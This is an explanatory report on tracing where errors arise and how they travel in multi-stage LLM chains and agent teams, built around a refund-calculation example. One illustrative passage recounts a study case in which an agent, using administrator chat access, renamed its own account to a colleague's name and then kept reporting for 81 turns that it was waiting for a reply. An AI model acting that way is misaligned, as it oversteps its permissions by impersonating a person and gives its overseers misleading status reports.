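# Where errors come from in chained language model systems, and how to find out

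## Chained systems and the ways an error can arise in them

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and returns more text. Many applications need to call a model more than once. For example, one call might find the relevant rule in a document, the next might work out a figure from it, and another might write the letter to the customer. Ordinary programs might search a database or run code between these calls. A system like this, in which the output of one part becomes the input of another, is called a *chain*.

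Mistakes in a chained system are hard to trace. If a letter written by the system states a wrong sum, the error may have come from the call that wrote it, an earlier call, the input document, or the way the parts fit together, and the letter would look the same in each case. *Attribution* means identifying the stage, step, input or combination responsible for the failure. To do that, we first need to know the possible causes.

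### From a fixed pipeline to a team of agents

The simplest chain is a pipeline, which *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines as a fixed sequence of stages, each a single model call with a fixed prompt. Only the first stage receives the problem. Each later stage receives the previous stage's output and a prompt stating that the original problem is not available, so it cannot look up a fact that the first stage left out. More generally, a *stage* is any unit with its own input and output, such as a model call, a tool call or one agent's turn. A *handoff* is the passing of one stage's output to another stage that uses it.

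Most real systems are looser. *Building effective agents* (2024), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, separates workflows, where a programmer sets the order of the calls in code, from agents, where the model directs its own process and picks its own tools. A workflow can be a plain sequence with a programmed check between two calls. For example, one call writes an outline, code checks that it meets certain criteria, and the next call writes the document. A workflow can also have a central model that splits a task, delegates the pieces to worker models and combines the results, so nobody knows before the run how many pieces there will be. An agent calls a tool, reads the result and uses it to choose the next call, so the list of stages exists only once the run is over.

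Teams of agents are at the far end of the range. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, working in parallel on a shared codebase without active human intervention. Agents in such a team can hand off work through shared files instead of messages. If one agent changes a file and another opens it later, any error in the file becomes part of the second agent's input.

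All of these systems include ordinary software as well as models. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the software that builds the prompts, calls the model and the tools, keeps track of state and returns the final answer. A harness can have bugs like any other program. The *record* of a run is the stored sequence of its messages, actions and tool results. Researchers also call it a trace, trajectory, transcript or log. The record is distinct from the run's outcome. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), an agent ends by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the booking succeeded only if the database holds a reservation.

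### One wrong refund, four histories

The rest of this report uses the example of a shop whose chain tells customers how much money they will get back. A customer returns an item that cost 80 euros, and the shop keeps a restocking fee of 25%, or 20 euros. The correct refund is 60 euros, but the chain answers 80.

The chain has two stages, both of them model calls. A policy reader receives the order and the shop's policy document, and hands on the price and the fee. A calculator receives that message and works out the refund. At least four different histories end in the same wrong answer:

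- (a) The dropped fee. The reader hands over a price of 80 euros and a fee of 25%, as it should. The calculator leaves out the fee and returns 80.
- (b) The outdated policy. Somebody supplied the chain with last year's policy document, which lists no fee. The reader reports a price of 80 euros and no fee, and the calculator returns 80.
- (c) The misread policy. The document is current and lists the 25% fee, but the reader takes it to mean that no fee applies. It reports 80 euros and no fee, and the calculator returns 80.
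- (d) The clashing instructions. The developer instructed the reader to report gross prices, before any fee comes off, and instructed the calculator to treat incoming amounts as already net, with the fee taken off. The reader sends 80 euros and a fee of 25%. The calculator treats the 80 as what remains after the fee, and returns 80.

Some of these errors can't be told apart from the messages alone. In the dropped fee and clashing instructions cases, the reader sends the same message and the calculator returns the same number, so only the calculator's instructions differ. The outdated policy and misread policy cases also share a message, but the document differs. The document may not show that the shop has since changed its rules, so identifying the outdated policy requires someone who knows the current rules, which may not appear anywhere in the run.

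### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three terms that are useful for tracing errors but that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

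In the misread policy example, the failure happens when the customer reads "80 euros". The error occurred earlier, when the reader passed the words "no fee" to the calculator, where customers could not see them. The fault is whatever made the reader misread the policy, such as an ambiguous heading in the document, a badly worded prompt, or a weakness of the model.

"Adjudged" is a well-chosen word because every cause has another cause behind it, and someone has to decide where to stop. If a bad prompt caused the error, for example, the prompt may be bad because someone wrote it in a hurry. Avižienis and colleagues treat a system as a set of components that are themselves systems, and they stop dividing it where further structure can't be discerned or is of no interest. In a chain, that point is usually the stage. "The reader misread the document" is enough for someone who wants to know which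 prompt to look at, but it doesn't explain why language models misread documents.

A fault may not cause an error, and an error may not cause a failure. A calculator prompt that tends to make the model lose fees is a dormant fault when an item carries no fee, and only an order with a fee, like the 80-euro one, can activate it. Even if the model misreads the fee, no failure follows if the customer cancels the return, because the chain never uses the misread fee.

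The definitions also apply at every level of a system, so the same output in a chain can be a failure, a fault or an error, depending on where one draws the boundary. When the reader hands over "no fee", the reader, taken as a component, has failed. For the calculator, that failure is an external fault that arrives through its input. For the chain as a whole, it is still only an error, since nothing has yet reached the customer.

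Wang and colleagues apply this vocabulary to language model agents, and one of their cases shows how far a cause can be from the *symptom*, the point at which the failure becomes visible. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and, for the remaining 81 turns, reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Someone looking only at the end of the run would see an agent stuck in a loop. Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the step where the agent decided to rename an account when it could have searched the staff directory.

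### What a stage should output

Calling the calculator's output wrong in one history and right in another requires a standard for the calculator by itself. This standard, the *stage specification*, defines what a stage should output for a given input, independent of the rest of the chain.

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses a tax return program to show how such a standard helps. One component computes a person's income for tax purposes, another computes the deductions (some of which depend on income), and a third writes the return. If the deductions are wrong because the income figure was wrong, the fault is in the income component, since the deductions component correctly processed the number it received. Judging each component by its own input gives a clear answer because each output is either correct or incorrect.

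That is rarely possible with learned models. Kästner and colleagues note that people often turn to machine learning because nobody can write the specification down. They then judge a model by how often it is right, with 99% good enough for some tasks and 30% a fine result for some hard ones. Their example is an image-captioning system, first analysed by Nushi and colleagues, that produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for a picture with no blender in it. A visual detector had reported a blender with low confidence, a language model had built an odd sentence around the word, and a ranking model had picked that sentence out of 500. The fault could lie with the detector for reporting the blender or with the ranker for not discounting it. Without an agreed division of duties, there is no fact about which component was wrong.

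This is a limit, but not a fatal one. As Kästner and colleagues also note, most conventional software has only informal specifications or no written ones, and engineers still assign blame by working out, when they need to, what a component should have done. They can do the same for many stages in a language model chain. This is easy for the refund calculator but hard for a stage told to "summarise the policy", because whether the summary may leave out the restocking fee depends on what it is for.

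A stage's prompt can differ from its specification, because the prompt may be vague or may contain instructions its author did not intend. In the refund example, the instructions are clear, and each stage's specification is to follow them.

### Where an error enters and how it travels

With a standard for each stage, the four histories yield four classes.

A *local error* is an output that violates the stage's specification even though the stage's input was correct and sufficient. The dropped fee is a local error of the calculator, which had the price and the fee but still returned 80. The misread policy is a local error of the reader. If the reader had sent the price without mentioning a fee, the calculator's input would have been insufficient, so returning 80 would not have been a local error of the calculator.

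An *inherited error* is already present in the input to the whole system, as with the outdated policy. Both stages worked correctly, and better fee extraction by the reader would not have found a fee in that document. Some researchers also use "inherited" for errors that a stage receives from an earlier stage, but in this report those are propagated errors.

An error in a stage's output is a *propagated error* if the stage received it from an earlier stage and passed it on. When the calculator turns the reader's false "no fee" into a refund of 80 euros, its output is wrong even though its arithmetic is right.

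An *interaction error* is a system failure that occurs although every stage meets its own specification on the input it received. The clashing instructions are of this kind. Read literally, the definition would take in the outdated policy too, since both stages met their specifications there as well, so the class has to be confined to cases in which the inputs to the whole system were sound. Engineers met this kind of failure long before language models. The standard example, which Kästner and colleagues repeat, is a telephone network in which call forwarding and call waiting each work alone and then compete over the same call on a busy line. Avižienis and colleagues allow for it as well: in their account a service can comply with its specification and still fail, because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. (Their own term "interaction fault" means something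 else, a fault that comes from a system's surroundings while it is in use, which is closer to the outdated policy.)

The terms local, inherited and interaction describe where an error entered the system, while propagated describes how it travelled, so a propagated error can also be any one of the other three. The misread policy is a local error for the reader and a propagated error for the calculator. The outdated policy also propagates, since it enters with the document and reaches the calculator through the reader's message. Saying that the calculator passed on an error is therefore never a full account, because it doesn't identify where the error came from.

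Real cases can be harder to classify than the refund. In the captioning system, the language model received a false word and also wrote a sentence that was implausible even for the words it had, so two errors affected its output. An error's class also depends partly on how the specifications are written. Suppose the developer had made the calculator responsible for checking whether an incoming price is gross or net. The clashing instructions would then produce the same messages and the same wrong refund, but the error would count as local because the calculator would have broken its specification.

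### Chance, and what would have happened

Language models usually vary from run to run, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. A model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text and, in normal use, draws one at random according to those probabilities, then repeats the process. Anthropic therefore treats success on a task as a rate, perhaps 90% on one task and 50% on another, and warns that an agent may pass a task once and fail it on the next run. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

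Conventional software also has faults that come and go. Avižienis and colleagues call them elusive, and write that most of the faults left in large, complex programs are of this kind, because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. An engineer who could recreate the exact combination would normally see the fault again, but with a sampled model, recreating the exact input does not guarantee that an error will recur. Developers can switch off the random draw by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, as Bu and colleagues did in their experiments, so that the model always takes the most probable continuation. This makes a run far easier to repeat but does not make the stage reliable, since a slightly different wording of the same order may still change the answer.

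Suppose the refund calculator drops the fee in one run out of five, even when the reader's message is perfect. After a failure of that kind, a developer suspects the reader, rewrites its prompt, runs the chain again and gets 60. It looks like a cure. But the untouched chain would have produced 60 in four runs out of five anyway, so the success is almost no evidence about the reader. What the developer needs to know is whether the change made the right answer more probable:

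P(answer is 60 | reader's prompt changed) > P(answer is 60 | reader's prompt unchanged)

One run on each side of a comparison cannot show whether something caused a failure, because causes in a sampled system raise or lower the chance of a failure but seldom guarantee it or rule it out.

Every claim about a cause in such a system implies a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened had one thing been different. For example, "The misreading caused the wrong refund" implies that if the reader had reported the 25% fee, the chain would have answered 60. The record covers only the run that took place, so it cannot show whether this is true. Wang and colleagues judged from records which safeguards could have caught an error, but they note that only a re-run with a safeguard in place can show whether it would have prevented the failure. Attribution methods differ a good deal in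 how directly they test such claims.

The counterfactual can also depend on chance. If the calculator drops one fee in five at random, a correct message from the reader would have led to the correct answer, 60, with a probability of 80%. The misreading is still a cause of the failure, because even a flawless calculator returns 80 when the message says "no fee". But correcting the misreading might not have fixed that particular run.

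A counterfactual also has to state what changes and what stays the same, as the clashing instructions show. The answer would have been 60 if the developer had told the calculator to expect gross prices, and it would also have been 60 if the developer had told the reader to report net amounts. Both statements are true, and neither identifies one stage as the source of the error. If the developer makes both changes, the reader reports 60, the calculator takes another 25% off, and the customer is offered 45 euros.

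## Errors a stage makes and errors it receives in its inputs

Rerunning a stage with the same model, prompt and settings, but on an input that is correct and contains everything the stage needs, shows whether the stage made an error or received it. If the error remains, it is local. If it disappears, it came in with the original input, either from an earlier stage or from outside the system.

In the misread policy case, the calculator returns 60 when a developer gives it "80 euros, fee of 25%", so the error did not start in the calculator. The reader already had a correct document, so if it outputs "no fee" again when the developer reruns it on that document, the error started in the reader. In the outdated policy case, the reader outputs the fee when given the current document, and the chain answers 60, so the error was in the old document.

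In the clashing instructions case, the reader and the calculator both pass the test, as expected for an interaction error. The calculator returns 60 when its input is correct, which here means the net price of 60 euros.

The test requires knowing the correct input, which is easy to determine for a price and a fee but much harder for a research plan that one agent hands to another. The test can also miss an error that a stage makes on top of a bad input. Suppose the calculator receives "80 euros, no fee" and returns 90. Given the correct message, it returns the correct answer, 60, so the test attributes the error to the reader, even though nothing in the reader's message explains the 90. A developer should also check whether the stage's output was right for the input it actually received.

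### The local error rate

Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the test gives a rate and not a yes or no. The *local error rate* of a stage is the probability that its output is wrong when its input is right:

P(output violates the stage specification | input is correct and sufficient)

To estimate how often a stage makes errors of its own, a developer collects inputs of the kind the stage receives in the chain, corrects any that are wrong, runs the stage on them and counts the bad outputs. The model's score on a *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks with known answers, may be a poor substitute for this estimate because the benchmark's inputs may not resemble the chain's.

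Suppose the refund calculator receives only correct inputs, but makes a mistake on 2% of orders where the fee is a fixed sum and on 20% of orders where the fee is a percentage. The same stage then has an error rate of 3.8% in a benchmark where one order in ten has a percentage fee, and 18.2% in a shop where nine in ten do.

The form of an input can matter as well as its content. A stage in a chain often receives another model's text, or text the harness has labelled as a tool result or a stored memory. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues presented identical wrong claims in maths and logic problems either as the model's own earlier thought or as text from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims differed by 23 to 93 percentage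 points. A benchmark that presents information in only one of these forms is therefore a poor guide to how models handle the others.

### Fabrication, misreading and wrong decisions

Wang and colleagues sort an agent's mistakes by what it did with its information. In a *fabrication*, the agent asserts a fact or result that it never observed. In a *misreading*, which they call an "integration" fault, the agent misunderstands or leaves out information that was in its input. In a *wrong decision*, the agent has adequate information but chooses badly. Annotators disagreed about these labels in a pilot, so the final instructions take them through a fixed series of questions.

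A 10% loyalty discount made up by the refund calculator is a fabrication. The dropped fee is a misreading. An agent makes a wrong decision if it has the price, the fee and the customer's stated wish for money, but issues store credit anyway. These errors need different repairs, because supplying a missing fact may prevent a fabrication but won't help an agent that already had the facts.

One common source of fabrication is guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures it with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, which a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as follows:

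incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate can also change a lot from one model to the next. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

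A model can answer most questions correctly and still have a high rate of wrong answers among the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on 11% of the others, or about 5 questions in 100. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable was therefore wrong on about 12 questions in 100, or 57% of those it did not get right. In a chain, Fable would supply more true facts than Carbon and also more false ones. Which model is better depends on what the next stage can do with "I don't know".

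These questions test what a model remembers. A policy reader is given the document, so its local error rate could be much lower than these figures, or higher if the document is long and confusing.

### Accidental and recurring errors

Two calculators with the same 20% error rate can fail in different ways. One makes accidental errors, dropping the fee at random in a fifth of its runs, whatever the order. The other makes recurring errors, always dropping the fee on a certain fifth of orders, perhaps those with a fee below 5%, and never on the rest. A benchmark that runs each order once would give them the same score.

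A developer can tell the erratic calculator from the consistent one by repeating the failed order. The erratic calculator has about a 1 in 3,000 chance (0.2⁵) of getting it wrong five more times in a row, while the consistent calculator will get it wrong every time. They also need different repairs. Running the stage five times and taking the majority answer cuts the erratic calculator's error rate from 20% to about 6%, but leaves the consistent calculator's at 20%. Most real stages lie between the two.

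A few successful repetitions don't show that a stage is reliable, because a stage that fails in 14% of its runs still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 repetitions in a row. Setting the temperature to zero can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an error that depends on one unlucky wording of the input look like a permanent weakness. Trying several wordings with the same content is a better check.

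### Errors from outside the system

An inherited error exists before the first stage runs. A customer may write "I paid 100 euros for this" about an item that cost 80, and a chain that takes the price from the request then starts from a false premise. The policy may be out of date. If an employee typed the wrong price into a database, the program that looks it up delivers a wrong number even though it works correctly. If the program fetched another customer's order, that would be a local error of the lookup stage. The brief, or task description, may also be defective. Wang and colleagues use this category only if the agent could not have known about the defect. A request with the wrong order number would qualify if nothing else identified the order.

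Many systems also keep a memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations that later runs can use. *MemGuard* (2026) distinguishes between information that the system never stored, information that it stored with key details wrong, entries that it failed to update, such as the user's old home city, and notes with no basis in the conversation.

Wiping an agent's memory to remove such errors can also delete sound information that it needs. In one case in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), a customer support agent failed because an update had distorted a summary in its memory. The faulty summary had led to 21 later items, including other memories, claims and final answers. Four of those memories were still sound because other evidence supported them. Deleting the memories that the agent had retrieved gave an incomplete answer, and a full reset destroyed the history it needed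 to answer.

### Correcting the memory, the question or both

A wrong answer can return to a system through its memory, if the system stores it, or through the user, who may believe it and base the next question on it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two routes in *When Errors Become Memories*. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns each and replaced the assistant's answer in the third turn with either a correct version or a nearly identical one that contained a false statement. One model used this answer to update the memory, and another model, playing the user, used it to write the next question. The researchers could give each model either version, so they could introduce the error through the memory, the question, both or neither.

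They then tried repairs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. A few turns after the error, they restored the clean dialogue (the "question" repair), the clean memory, or both. In the turns that followed, they asked directly about the false fact. The table gives the average difference from a conversation that never contained the error.

| Repair | False statement appears more often by | Reduction |
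|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 percentage points | |
| Question | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| Memory | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

This applies the correct-input test to a stage with two inputs. The answering model stayed the same, and correcting both inputs removed almost all of the extra errors, so the model was not producing them by itself.

The larger share for memory may not hold elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues kept only conversations in which the false statement had entered the memory, 125 of the 144 for this model, which favours the memory route. They tested the repairs with only one model and one memory design, which rewrites its notes after every turn so that old errors gradually fade. In a second design, which stores each exchange as a separate entry, the false entry stayed. They also had a clean copy of the memory to restore, which a developer with a real failure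 seldom has.

Their results also show why a developer should not wait for an inherited error to reappear in conversation. Just after the error, the false statement appeared in ordinary answers 58 percentage points more often than in a clean conversation, but twelve turns later the difference was only 4 points. The false statement lasted longer in memory and in answers to direct questions.

### Missing evidence and misused evidence

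A stage can fail because an earlier stage didn't pass it the information it needed. *MemDoctor* (2026) divides a memory system into four stages: writing a record, updating the store, retrieving records for a question, and answering. If the needed record exists but the retriever doesn't select it, the retriever made the error and the answering stage received insufficient input. If the answering stage received the record and the answer is still wrong, the answering stage made the error.

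Its answer errors include "retrieval distraction", where the model receives the right evidence but other retrieved records lead it to a wrong answer, and "false recall", where the model invents an answer about something the conversation never mentioned.

In cases of retrieval distraction, it is open to dispute which stage made the error. Suppose a retriever gives the policy reader both the current policy and last year's, and the reader uses the old one. *MemDoctor* would place the error in the reader, because its input included the right fee. But one could also argue that the retriever should have left the old policy out. A developer can remove the old policy and run the reader again. If the reader now reports the right fee, the extra document made the difference. Whether the retriever was wrong to supply it depends on whether its job was to return only the current policy or just to include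 it in the results.

### Coding agents that inherit their own work

Files can carry errors from one task to the next, as memory does. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) arranged 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 sequences, with overlapping code in each sequence. Agents worked on each bug under two conditions. In the clean condition, the code already contained the correct human fixes for all the earlier bugs. In the inherited condition, it contained whatever the agent had done about them. The agent started a fresh conversation for each bug, so only the code carried over.

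Jin and colleagues tested seven models, each with three ways of managing long conversations. On average, the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs in the clean condition and 36.5% in the inherited condition, and all 21 combinations of model and method did worse with inherited code. Letting the agent keep its earlier conversation barely helped, raising the average to 36.9%.

With inherited code, GPT-5.5 fixed 62.5% of the first bugs in a sequence, when there was nothing yet to inherit, but only 28.2% of the third. The later bugs were not harder in themselves, since with clean code it fixed 61.2% of the first bugs and 75.9% of the third.

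Using the setup that keeps the full conversation history within a task, Jin and colleagues also took 663 failures on second and third bugs and checked whether the same agent could fix the same bug from clean code. It could in 318 cases (48%), and they attribute those failures to the inherited code.

Chance affects this count, because an agent that fixes a certain bug half the time, whatever code it starts from, will sometimes fail in one condition and succeed in the other. These accidents happen in both directions, so they largely cancel out in the overall failure rates. On second bugs, the failure rate rose from 35.7% with clean code to 60.7% with inherited code. The extra 25 points are 41% of all the failures with inherited code, close to the 43% that Jin and colleagues found by matching individual failures.

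Jin and colleagues kept only sequences in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half of the bugs from clean code, so their 48% is not a general figure for coding agents. This selection removed many bugs that agents would have failed to fix even from clean code, which probably raised the share of failures due to inherited code. *SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out successive upgrades of software packages, reports that they resolved 44.8% on average. That figure depends on both the difficulty of the upgrades and any harm from the agents' earlier changes, and can't by itself separate the two.

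Where Jin and colleagues could trace the damage to a shared file, the earlier fix had done too little in about nine cases out of ten. In one project, the human fix had changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. A later test failed even though the agent's later change was correct.

### Where the system begins

The agent itself wrote the faulty code in these experiments, so whether the error is inherited or propagated depends only on what we count as the system. If the system is a single bug fix, the error is inherited, because the faulty code existed before the run began. If the system is the whole sequence, the error is propagated, because an earlier stage produced the code.

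Likewise, a false note saved to memory last week is an inherited error in today's conversation and a propagated error in a system that includes both conversations. The shares of inherited errors in two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies draw the system boundary in the same place. In practice, it makes sense to draw it around what the investigator can change. Someone who controls only today's conversation can only check the note, while someone who controls the whole system can also repair the stage that wrote it.

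### Insufficient inputs and unclear prompts

An input can be true and still leave out something the stage needs. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tests check for details missing from the bug descriptions. An agent that fails such a test has not necessarily made a local error, since it may have had no way to know about the requirement.

Whether an input is sufficient also depends on which outputs the specification allows. If the refund calculator must always return a number, a message with only the price is insufficient. If it may also reply "fee missing", the same message is enough for a correct response, and returning 80 is a local error. Guesses on AA-Omniscience are errors for the same reason, because a model that doesn't know the answer can always decline.

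The correct-input test keeps the prompt fixed as part of the stage, so if a vague prompt leads the reader to omit fees, the error is local to the reader. A local error can therefore come from the prompt or the model. To find out which, a developer can rewrite only the prompt and keep the model and the document the same.

In a team of agents, one agent may write another's instructions during the run. A bad instruction is then the output of an earlier stage, and an agent that acts on it passes on a propagated error. If the user wrote the bad instruction, it is part of the brief, and the error is inherited.

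### Whether a stage should check its input

So far, a stage that correctly processes a wrong input has not counted as making an error, which keeps attribution clear. If the calculator were also at fault for accepting "no fee", one misreading by the reader would count as two errors, and in a chain of ten stages it could count as ten. Some errors, such as the outdated policy, may also be impossible for a stage to detect.

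Checking can also raise false alarms. Suppose 2% of the reader's messages are wrong, and the calculator runs a check that catches 90% of the wrong ones but also flags 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 messages, it would flag 18 wrong ones and 49 correct ones, so most of its warnings would be false.

Most people would expect a shop clerk to ask before refunding more than the customer paid, no matter who supplied the figure. Evidence of an error is often available before a run fails. Wang and colleagues found it in the records of 72% of the 95 failed runs they studied, and in 88% of the runs with such evidence, no agent acted on it. These numbers don't show that a particular stage should have noticed the error, because a language model did the annotation and its categories for unused evidence include evidence that no agent saw.

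Much of this disagreement is about the specification. As with the gross and net prices, if a stage is instructed to check its input and has what it needs to do so, a mistake it misses is a local error. A wrong message is then a suitable input, just as a text full of spelling mistakes is for a proofreader. If the instructions don't mention checking, the complaint is that the developer should have asked for it.

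The correct-input test has to change for a stage that is supposed to check its inputs. Replacing the bad message with a good one would make any checker look reliable, because it would have nothing to catch. The developer should instead give the stage messages with known mistakes, along with the evidence that exposes them, and count how many mistakes it misses. A high count would show that the check is weak, but the reader stage would still have introduced the original mistake.

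## How errors pass down the chain

An error that one stage passes to the next may reach the customer unchanged, or it can grow, disappear or turn into a different error. How often each happens determines whether adding stages makes a chain's answers better or worse.

### What a stage can do with a wrong input

In the misread policy case, the reader reports a price of 80 euros and no fee. If the calculator returns 80, it *passes on* the error. If the calculator also receives the policy, it may find the fee and return 60, which *corrects* the error. Or it may detect that a fee is missing, assume a fee of 10% and return 72, which *replaces* the error with a different one.

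A stage *enlarges* an error when it spreads the error to more of the work. For example, if a stage misreads a shop's policy and saves "this shop charges no restocking fee" to the chain's memory, that one misreading can cause a wrong refund on every later return.

An error is *masked* if it stays in the run but makes no difference to the result. If the shop waives the fee for this customer, 80 euros is the right refund, whatever the reader's output was. Two errors can also cancel out. A reader that subtracts the fee from the price too early and a calculator that doesn't subtract fees together produce the correct 60 euros, and repairing only one makes the refund wrong.

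A correct answer doesn't show that every stage worked. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged messages between agents. In one set of runs, every task succeeded even though an agent had accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of those runs.

Finally, a stage can *spoil* a correct input, as the calculator does when it drops the fee. This is the local error described in the previous section.

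### The error rate from stage to stage

Let e(k) be the probability that the output of stage k is wrong. "Wrong" here means wrong for the customer, so it includes an 80 that the calculator correctly worked out from "no fee". Let a be the local error rate, and let r be the *repair rate*, the probability that a stage turns a wrong input into a right output. An output is wrong if the stage received a wrong input and didn't repair it, or received a correct input and spoiled it:

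e(k) = e(k−1)(1 − r) + (1 − e(k−1))a

Suppose the chain starts from a correct input, so e(0) = 0, and that a = 0.05 and r = 0.2 at every stage. The first stage is wrong 5% of the time. The second is wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 8.75%.

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate with repair | 5.0% | 8.75% | 11.6% | 13.7% | 15.3% |
| Error rate without repair | 5.0% | 9.75% | 14.3% | 18.5% | 22.6% |

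Without repair, the error rate is 1 − (1 − a)^k, which approaches 100% in a long chain. With repair, it levels off where repairs and new errors balance. Setting e(k) equal to e(k−1) gives a limit of a/(a + r), here 20%.

This limit is also a break-even point. A stage with these rates repairs more answers than it spoils when more than 20% of its inputs are wrong, and does more harm than good when fewer are. The same reviewing stage can therefore improve a poor chain and damage a good one. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) derives the same condition in terms of right answers. For a review to help, the repair rate must be more than three times the spoiling rate when 75% of answers are right beforehand, and more than nineteen times when 95% are right.

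To measure the two rates, a developer has to compare each task's result before and after a stage, because the totals show only the net change. Reitich takes a published result in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 maths problems and went from 191 right to 183. It may have spoiled 8 right answers and repaired none, or spoiled 17 and repaired all 9 wrong ones.

One of Reitich's own experiments shows how much a bad input can lower a model's accuracy. Llama 3.2 attempted 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again with worked solutions from another model, Mistral, which got only 35% right by itself. With Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 32 of its wrong answers but missed 114 problems it had gotten right alone, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and missed 10 problems it had gotten right.

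### Why the rates do not stay fixed

If a and r are the rates measured at each stage on a given set of tasks, the recurrence is true by arithmetic. It becomes a prediction, which can be wrong, when someone assumes that the rates are the same at every stage or will hold for new tasks. It also leaves out everything about an input except whether it is right.

A stage's ability to repair an earlier error depends on the information it receives. The refund calculator never receives the policy, so it has almost no chance of repairing a misreading of it. The pipelines of Bu and colleagues have the same weakness, because only the first stage receives the problem. Giving later stages the original document should raise r, although they may then misread it themselves.

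Errors that survive one check may also be harder to catch at the next. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) follows invented claims through a chain of four agents. At the first handoff 24.6% of claims escaped detection, at the second 48.3%, and at the third 89.3%. If escapes were independent, 10.6% of the claims would survive all three handoffs, but 16.2% did. One likely reason is that the first check removes the obvious inventions and leaves the plausible ones. Agents also rework the claims, and by the end the information needed to check the original may be gone.

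When errors are dependent, a calculation that assumes independence can also make a chain look worse than it is. If each of ten items in a list has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole list is right about 35% of the time. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives this calculation and points out that a misread constraint makes all the items that depend on it fail together. If every error came from a misreading shared by all ten items, 90% of the lists would be entirely right and the other 10% entirely wrong.

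The rates also change with the tasks and the inputs. Reitich found that averages over easy and hard problems could predict badly when the mix changed. In another test, a model revising 357 working programs broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when it also received material from a second model. Combining the rates of two successive operations came close, on average, to the result measured directly on the same sample. The match was worse on new samples, especially when a rate was based on few cases.

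Lowering a is sometimes easier than raising r. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes correcting errors at each small step, before they can accumulate. With a majority vote among three independent attempts, a local error rate of 5% would fall to about 0.7%, and a five-stage chain without any repair would fail 3.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. As with the erratic and consistent calculators, voting helps only if the attempts don't share the same mistake.

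### Detecting an error and finding the right answer

To repair an error, a stage has to reject the wrong input and produce the right answer in its place. A stage that rejects half of its wrong inputs and produces the right answer for 40% of those has a repair rate of 20%.

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) uses these two steps to sort what an agent does with an earlier answer into four regimes.

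| Earlier answer | Agent's answer | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Unchanged | Boundary |
| Wrong | Unchanged | Inherit-propagate |
| Wrong | Changed to the right one | Detect-correct |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong one | Detect-miscorrect |

The study tested five models, from a very small Llama to GPT-4.1, on four sets of maths and science questions. In one method, three agents debated their answers over five rounds. In the other, a single model reviewed its own answer. The main analysis covers 14 combinations of model, question set and method.

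In the debates, agents changed between 1.3% and 21% of their answers, depending on the model and the questions. On hard maths problems, GPT-4.1 changed its answers about seven times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their initial accuracy was similar. Across all 14 combinations of model and questions, between 53% and 94% of the new answers were wrong. Getting a model to reconsider is therefore not enough to correct an error, because the model will often switch to another wrong answer.

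For these "detection" rates, Nilayam and colleagues count any changed answer as a detection, including changes due to chance or formatting. A person who checked 30 cases agreed with the automatic rule in 73% of them, and in 93% after the researchers resolved problems with unreadable answers. The rates are shares of all answers, right and wrong, so 1.3% is not the share of errors that a model found.

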